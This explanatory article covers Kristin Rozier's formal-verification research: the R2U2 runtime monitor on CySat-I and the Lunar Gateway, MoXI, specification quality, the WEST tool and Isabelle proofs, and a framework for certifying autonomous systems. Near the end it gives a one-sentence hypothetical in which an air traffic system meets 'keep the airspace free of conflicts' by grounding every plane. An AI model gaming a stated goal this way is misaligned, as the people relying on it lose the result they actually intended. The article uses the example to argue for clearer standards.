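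Aurandt and colleagues tested this in mock launches on Earth, using the power system's interface to switch things on and off at the wrong times. CySat-I recovered from eight different faults without an error. R2U2 also exposed a possible mistake in the part of the manufacturer's firmware that records voltage drops, and the manufacturer investigated it. The firmware finding may be the most persuasive result, because nobody had introduced the problem deliberately.

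The launch slipped from October 2022 to August 2024, and astronauts released the satellite in October 2024. Inside Iowa State's *A Cyclone satellite orbits Earth* (2024) covered the first unsuccessful attempts to point its antenna. According to Iowa State University, the satellite re-entered the atmosphere on January 14, 2025, and the team never established communication with it, even with help from amateur observers, so nobody can tell whether R2U2 detected or fixed anything in orbit.

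*R2U2 Playground* (2025), which introduces a visualization tool for the monitor, nevertheless lists CySat-I among successful deployments. For this satellite, the evidence comes from the mock launches. The list also includes Nova Somnium, an Iowa State sounding rocket. Benjamin Hertz, Zachary Luppen and Rozier integrated R2U2 into a sounding rocket's control system in 2021. In 2020, Matthew Cauwels, Abigail Hammer and others worked with Jones and Rozier on adding it to an automated traffic management system for drones.

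### The Lunar Gateway

NASA designed the Lunar Gateway as a space station to orbit the Moon. The top layer of its control software, the Vehicle System Manager, is meant to manage the whole station's mission, faults and resources autonomously. The Gateway project surveyed the available tools and chose R2U2 to monitor this software, mainly because R2U2 did not interfere with the system, had already run in real time on safety-critical systems, and was open source and worked with NASA's flight software, according to *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* (Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, 2022).

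Gateway engineers write requirements as assume-guarantee contracts, which guarantee something only when a certain condition holds. One example is "if resource R is active, exactly one task is using it". That statement is also true whenever R is not active, so Kempa and colleagues added a third result, "inactive", for when the condition does not hold. They also let engineers use readable names instead of labels such as "a0" and "s3".

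The Gateway team has since connected R2U2 to the Vehicle System Manager. A separate program sends R2U2 telemetry and responds to its results. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* describes the results as encouraging but preliminary. In a 2026 talk, NASA engineers described a further step, software that automatically generates contracts from a mission timeline and traces each failure to a task on that timeline. NASA has not launched the station, so this is still development work.

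### "Flight-certified" or "flight-certifiable"

Burnett-Larkins calls R2U2 "the only open-source, flight-certified runtime verification engine". In 2022, Kempa and colleagues called it "flight-certifiable", a weaker claim with better support. They were still converting R2U2 from a research tool and had not finished its documentation. No later account names a certificate, its issuing authority or the aircraft it covered. Authorities generally approve software as part of a particular vehicle, so a certificate for one mission would not automatically apply to the next.

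In 2022, the team's 66 unit tests ran 98.1% of the lines of code but only 52.3% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take. Kempa and colleagues attributed the low branch figure to debugging code that the flight version leaves out. They also compared R2U2's output with that of a slower, simpler program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs.

In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* (2025), Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory mistakes possible in C. While proving the design correct by hand, they found mistakes in the shared queues from the Robonaut2 project. As published in 2020, a queue with room for one result always appeared empty, so nothing could read from it. Version 3.0 still needed two extra slots in every queue to hide a remaining problem. The 2020 proofs had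 missed this because they assumed that the basic reading and writing operations were correct.

The rewrite also made R2U2 faster and smaller. An "or" now takes one instruction instead of four. The formula "p until q" is true if q is true at the first step that counts. The old version still waited for the value of p in that case, but the new one reports the result at once. Aurandt and colleagues used Verus, a tool for checking Rust code against mathematical conditions, to verify the code for 25 operators.

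The word "only" in Burnett-Larkins's description depends on the qualifier "flight-certified", because NASA has its own open-source monitor, Copilot. Copilot turns each specification into a new C program, and a companion tool can prove that the program matches the specification. R2U2 can load new formulas without any change to its own program, which is an advantage on a distant spacecraft. But R2U2 has to be correct for every formula anyone might load, which is harder to prove than the correctness of one program. Copilot seems better suited to a fixed set of requirements, and R2U2 to a set that will change during the mission.

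Rozier's group has also started using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024), Kosaian, Wang and colleagues used it to check proofs about a method that evaluates a formula one time step at a time. With one-second steps, for example, if the requirement is "the aircraft climbs within three seconds" and the aircraft is not climbing now, the requirement at the next step becomes "the aircraft climbs within two seconds". *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* (2025) extends the approach to a program that converts a formula into patterns describing every behavior that satisfies it. Engineers can check these patterns for behavior the formula should not allow.

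### MoXI

Rozier's other large NSF project was for researchers who develop model checkers. Rozier, Shankar and colleagues pointed out in *CCRI* that the best tools were closed-source and accepted different modeling languages. Researchers who wanted to compare a new algorithm with an existing one often had to reimplement the old one themselves. A faster result might then reflect better programming rather than a better algorithm. Rozier's own 2006 experiments had the same weakness.

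She worked with Natarajan Shankar of SRI International, Cesare Tinelli of the University of Iowa, and Vardi on a solution, a shared language called MoXI ("Model eXchange Interlingua"). Anyone with a new modeling language or algorithm only has to write a translator to or from MoXI. Connecting six modeling languages directly to ten model checkers could take 60 translators, while going through MoXI would take 16.

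The NSF:CCRI Team's *A Model Checking Intermediate Language* (2023) set out MoXI's design. Since programs would do most of the writing and reading, the team chose a simple syntax with few shortcuts, a wide range of data types and precisely defined meanings. A MoXI model consists of logical formulas that describe the states a system can start in and the steps it can take. For a counter, these could be "x is 0 at the start" and "the next x is x plus 1". The notation extends SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether formulas about numbers and other data can be true. Rozier, Dureja and colleagues published the language in *MoXI* (2024).

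The first tools came out the same year. *The MoXI Model Exchange Tool Suite*, by Johannsen, Nukala and colleagues, describes translators from SMV, the language of the NuSMV model checker, to MoXI, and from MoXI to Btor2, a lower-level language for hardware model checkers. The tools also translate counterexamples back into the original language, so engineers can read them in terms of the model they wrote. The team promoted MoXI in a tutorial at the 2023 Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design conference and at OSSyM, a workshop at the 2024 Computer Aided Verification conference.

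Within months, a group in Munich built its own model checker for MoXI, *MoXIchecker* (2024). The original tools use Btor2, which represents numbers as fixed-length strings of bits and so cannot exactly express a model with unlimited integers or real numbers, even though MoXI can. MoXIchecker avoids this problem by working on MoXI models directly. An outside tool this early is a good start for a proposed standard, but MoXI will make comparisons fairer only if the developers of many competing model checkers adopt it.

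## Her public views on specifying and certifying autonomous systems

Rozier told Futurum Careers in 2022 that testing cannot rule out a dangerous behavior. She and five co-authors had already made the same argument in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020). They added that testing comes late in a project because it needs a complete program to run, while formal verification can start on a partial design.

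A proof covers only the model and specification it uses. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a model always leaves out part of the real system, so engineers still have to check the results against the real environment. Testing covers far fewer cases but runs the actual software, and Fisher and colleagues call it a useful complement to formal methods.

### Specification as the bottleneck

The other input, the specification, is the subject of *Specification* (2016), which Rozier expanded from an invited talk that July. She called specification "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

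Her evidence came from her own air traffic projects. In the first, preparing the model and specifications took more than ten times as long as checking them. Preparing the later comparison of 1,620 designs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the automatic verification averaged about five minutes per design, or roughly 135 hours in total.

These figures show that preparation takes most of the work, but they don't separate specifications from models. Rozier singled out specifications partly because researchers are developing synthesis, in which a program generates a design that satisfies a given formula. Synthesis could eventually remove much of the work of modeling, but somebody would still have to supply the formula. She wrote that the field really needed "LTL Genesis", a way of producing the formulas.

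Rozier found that some critical systems at NASA never had requirements that a logician would consider formal. Other projects defined theirs only when testing began. Even the early documents could mix how a system works, how it should behave and why it complies with a rule, sometimes in one sentence. She cited US Air Force research estimating that about 70% of faults arise in the early design phases, but that engineers find only 3.5% before integration and testing. Removing a fault at the end can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

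She compared several sources of specifications without choosing a winner:

- **People.** Designers can learn to write LTL, or work in pairs with formal methods specialists. This can produce accurate formulas and better thinking about the design, but it is slow to learn and nothing about it is automatic.
- **English documents.** A program can translate them into formulas. Unstated assumptions and slang cause trouble, and it is hard to measure how close the result is to what the designers intended.
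- **Existing systems.** A program can extract rules from code or from recorded runs. Recordings show only what happened to occur, and the code has to exist first.
- **A "wizard".** Software can guide an engineer through the parts of a system and suggest formulas. Similar tools had failed to catch on, but Rozier thought that standard components and libraries of formula patterns gave the idea another chance.

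Her doubts about translation predate large language models, which handle loose English far better than the tools of 2016 did, but confirming what the designers intended is still difficult.

Rozier was intrigued by a proposal from the computer scientist Andreas Zeller to combine the automatic methods and get specifications from code "for free", but she objected that the code then serves as the specification. The approach is no help in early design, when there is no code, and a rule extracted from faulty code may describe the fault.

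She recommended judging a specification's quality with the satisfiability checks from her doctorate and three others. Vacuity checking looks for parts of a formula that make no difference to the result. Realizability checking tests whether a system can satisfy the formula however its environment behaves. For example, "never come within five miles of another aircraft" is satisfiable, but no autopilot can guarantee it if the other aircraft is faster and flies straight at it. This check's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Coverage checking looks for behavior that no requirement addresses, although researchers disagree about how to define it. Even together, the four checks cannot establish that a specification expresses what the engineers wanted.

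Rozier also wanted to make good specifications easier to write. Earlier researchers had cataloged common formula patterns for design, but she found that monitoring a real aircraft called for different ones. From her experience with R2U2, she proposed five:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Ignore a laser altimeter above the height where it stops working |
| Rate | If a sensor shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows, the sensor is faulty |
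| Relationship | Three altimeters should agree, apart from noise |
| Control sequence | After a takeoff command, the engines start, the aircraft taxis and then it climbs |
| Consistency | The flight computer and autopilot should agree on the next waypoint |

The patterns were informal, and she left their exact definitions to future work. She was also trying out a graph database that would link each formula to the sensors it uses and the diagnoses that depend on it, so engineers could search and reuse specifications.

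### Showing engineers what a formula means

Rozier's later collaborations addressed the gap between what a formula means and what its writer intended. *What's in a Name?*, by Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, takes an example from her air traffic work. Under the requirement, if TSAFE sends an aircraft a command, the controller should "then" hand off control. The formula must specify whether "then" means at the next step or at some later time, and theirs uses the next step. In the air traffic project, a subtle mistake in formalizing one requirement had hidden a real safety concern.

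Rozier and her three co-authors built a tool that draws an LTL formula as a timeline, a format aerospace engineers already use. For "eventually a", it draws a stretch of any length in which a is false, a step in which a is true, and an endless stretch in which anything can happen. The tool uses Spot, one of the translators from Rozier's 2006 experiments, to build an automaton, then turns it into a picture. A formula can have several correct pictures, and the tool doesn't always find the simplest.

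Every MLTL formula covers a limited time, so a tool can describe every acceptable behavior. *Mission-time LTL (MLTL) Formula Validation Via Regular Expressions*, by Elwing, Gamboa-Guzman and colleagues, introduced such a tool, WEST, in 2023. It writes 1 for true, 0 for false and S for "either", with a comma between time steps.

An example requirement is "if there is a climb command now, the aircraft climbs now or at the next step". In each pair of symbols below, the first stands for the command and the second for climbing.

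| Pattern | Behaviors it includes |
|---|---|
| 0S, SS | No command at the first step |
| S1, SS | The aircraft climbs at the first step |
| SS, S1 | The aircraft climbs at the second step |

These three patterns cover 14 of the 16 possible two-step behaviors. The first shows that the aircraft may climb without a command. An engineer who wanted to forbid that can see that the formula is too weak, but WEST cannot check the formula against the engineer's intent. The number of possible behaviors also grows exponentially with the number of variables and time steps. Elwing and colleagues merge patterns that differ in one symbol, which usually, but not always, keeps the output from growing that fast.

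### Checking the tools

A bug in WEST could lead an engineer to trust a bad formula, so Wang, Kosaian and Rozier verified its algorithm in Isabelle/HOL. They proved that a sufficiently long behavior satisfies a formula exactly when it matches one of the patterns. The step that combines two sets of patterns with "and" took about 15 lines in the original proof sketch and about 1,800 in the computer-checked version. Wang and Kosaian (2025) published the full proof in *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic to Regular Expressions*, so others can rerun it or build on it.

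The proof applies to the algorithm, but the WEST program that engineers use is separate, handwritten code. To check that code, the team had Isabelle generate a new program from the verified algorithm and compared the two on 1,662 formulas. *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* reports that a verified comparison method confirmed equivalent results for all but four formulas, on which it timed out after four hours. An older, unverified method found no differences on any of them.

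This is strong evidence for WEST, but it comes from testing and so has the limit that Rozier stresses. Engineers could use the generated program instead, but it times out more often on deeply nested formulas. It also depends on an unverified script for reading formulas and on Isabelle's code generator, which is not fully verified.

Kosaian, Wang and colleagues had already shown the value of such proofs in 2024, when they formalized the step-by-step evaluation method from Li and Rozier's *MLTL benchmark generation via formula progression* and found that two of its three main theorems were false as stated.

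One error concerned recordings that end too soon. For example, a requirement might be "the door is closed at steps 0 and 1", and the recording might stop after step 0 with the door closed. MLTL's definition makes this requirement false because step 1 is missing. But the method processes step 0 first, then checks the rest of the requirement against an empty recording, and the definition makes that remainder true. The other theorem lacked the condition that the recording be long enough to determine whether the formula is true.

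Both theorems hold once their conditions are corrected, and the algorithm did not need to change. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* describes the length condition as harmless in practice, since real recordings are usually long. Still, specialists had written and published these proofs, and the mistakes came to light only when every step had to be written out for a computer to check.

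### A framework for certification

The most detailed account of certification that Rozier co-wrote is a 2020 paper with Michael Fisher, Viviana Mascardi, Bernd-Holger Schlingloff, Michael Winikoff and Neil Yorke-Smith, published in a journal in 2021. Its authors are listed alphabetically, and the paper alone doesn't show which proposals are hers. It does, however, repeat her 2016 argument about specifications and use automated air traffic control as a recurring example.

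Certification here means that an independent body determines whether a system complies with regulations. Fisher and colleagues divided an autonomous system into three layers, because each needs different evidence:

| Layer | Task | Equivalent in a human pilot's world | Available methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Respond to sensors and control movement | Autopilot | Proofs about physical control, simulation, testing, monitoring |
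| Rules | Follow the rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, code analysis, testing, monitoring |
| Principles | Decide what to do when no rule fits, or when to break one | Airmanship | Model checking of the decision program; little else is established |

The last layer matters in cases such as a falling drone, which may have to cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area to avoid crashing among people. A regulator would want to know the reason for that decision as well as the result. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit needs a different correction from one that speeds to avoid a collision. Fisher and colleagues therefore favored separate decision software with explicit goals and beliefs, which a model checker can examine.

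They suggested using the license a human needs for the same job as a starting point for the requirements. The tests would have to change, because a written exam shows that a student pilot understands the rules, but software could memorize the answers without being able to apply them. Examiners should therefore put the software through realistic scenarios. Licensing also assumes common sense. No regulation requires a pilot to keep checking that both wings are attached, but an autonomous system may have no sensor for a missing wing and no rule about what to do next.

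Because existing standards rely on human interpretation, Rozier and her coauthors proposed that regulators consider separate standards for software that takes over human decisions. These standards should state what the system must do, what overall result it should achieve and what it must never do, including things too obvious to tell a person. They should also state how much work the system has to handle. Otherwise, an air traffic system could satisfy "keep the airspace free of conflicts" by grounding every plane.

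The paper illustrated the framework with seven kinds of system, from robot vacuum cleaners to driverless trains, but did not take any of them through certification. It also set aside the question of what makes a decision good. That leaves a large gap in the principles layer, because somebody must choose to rank a parked car below a pedestrian before a model checker can show that software follows that ranking. The paper left it to regulators to seek agreement among governments, manufacturers and the public.

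### Systems that learn

Precise specifications are harder to write for systems that learn or that work in surroundings nobody can fully describe. In 2022, Rozier told Futurum Careers that such systems "present a new frontier for formal methods".

Fisher and colleagues had objected to existing certification because regulators often assume that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list won't change during the system's life. The list is never complete in an open environment, and if the system also learns during use, its designers can't be sure how it will behave.

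Fisher and colleagues proposed verifying systems that learn while those systems are running, and perhaps restricting what they can learn so that they can't violate the most important requirements. A home robot that acquires a new behavior, for example, would need some way to check it against the regulations. The robot could stop working during the check or use a method fast enough to keep up. Fisher and colleagues did not test either idea, and they listed the verification of machine learning as an open research question.

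A monitor can enforce an altitude limit regardless of how a learned controller makes its decisions. Monitoring helps less when a learned component supplies the monitor's data. A monitor for the rule "never land while a person is on the runway" needs data on whether anyone is there, and if its only source is the aircraft's learned vision system, it will miss anyone that system misses. Even a reliable monitor may report a violation too late. Fisher and colleagues concede that runtime verification is unsuitable for requirements that a system must never violate, so engineers still need to prove that the system meets those requirements before it goes into use.
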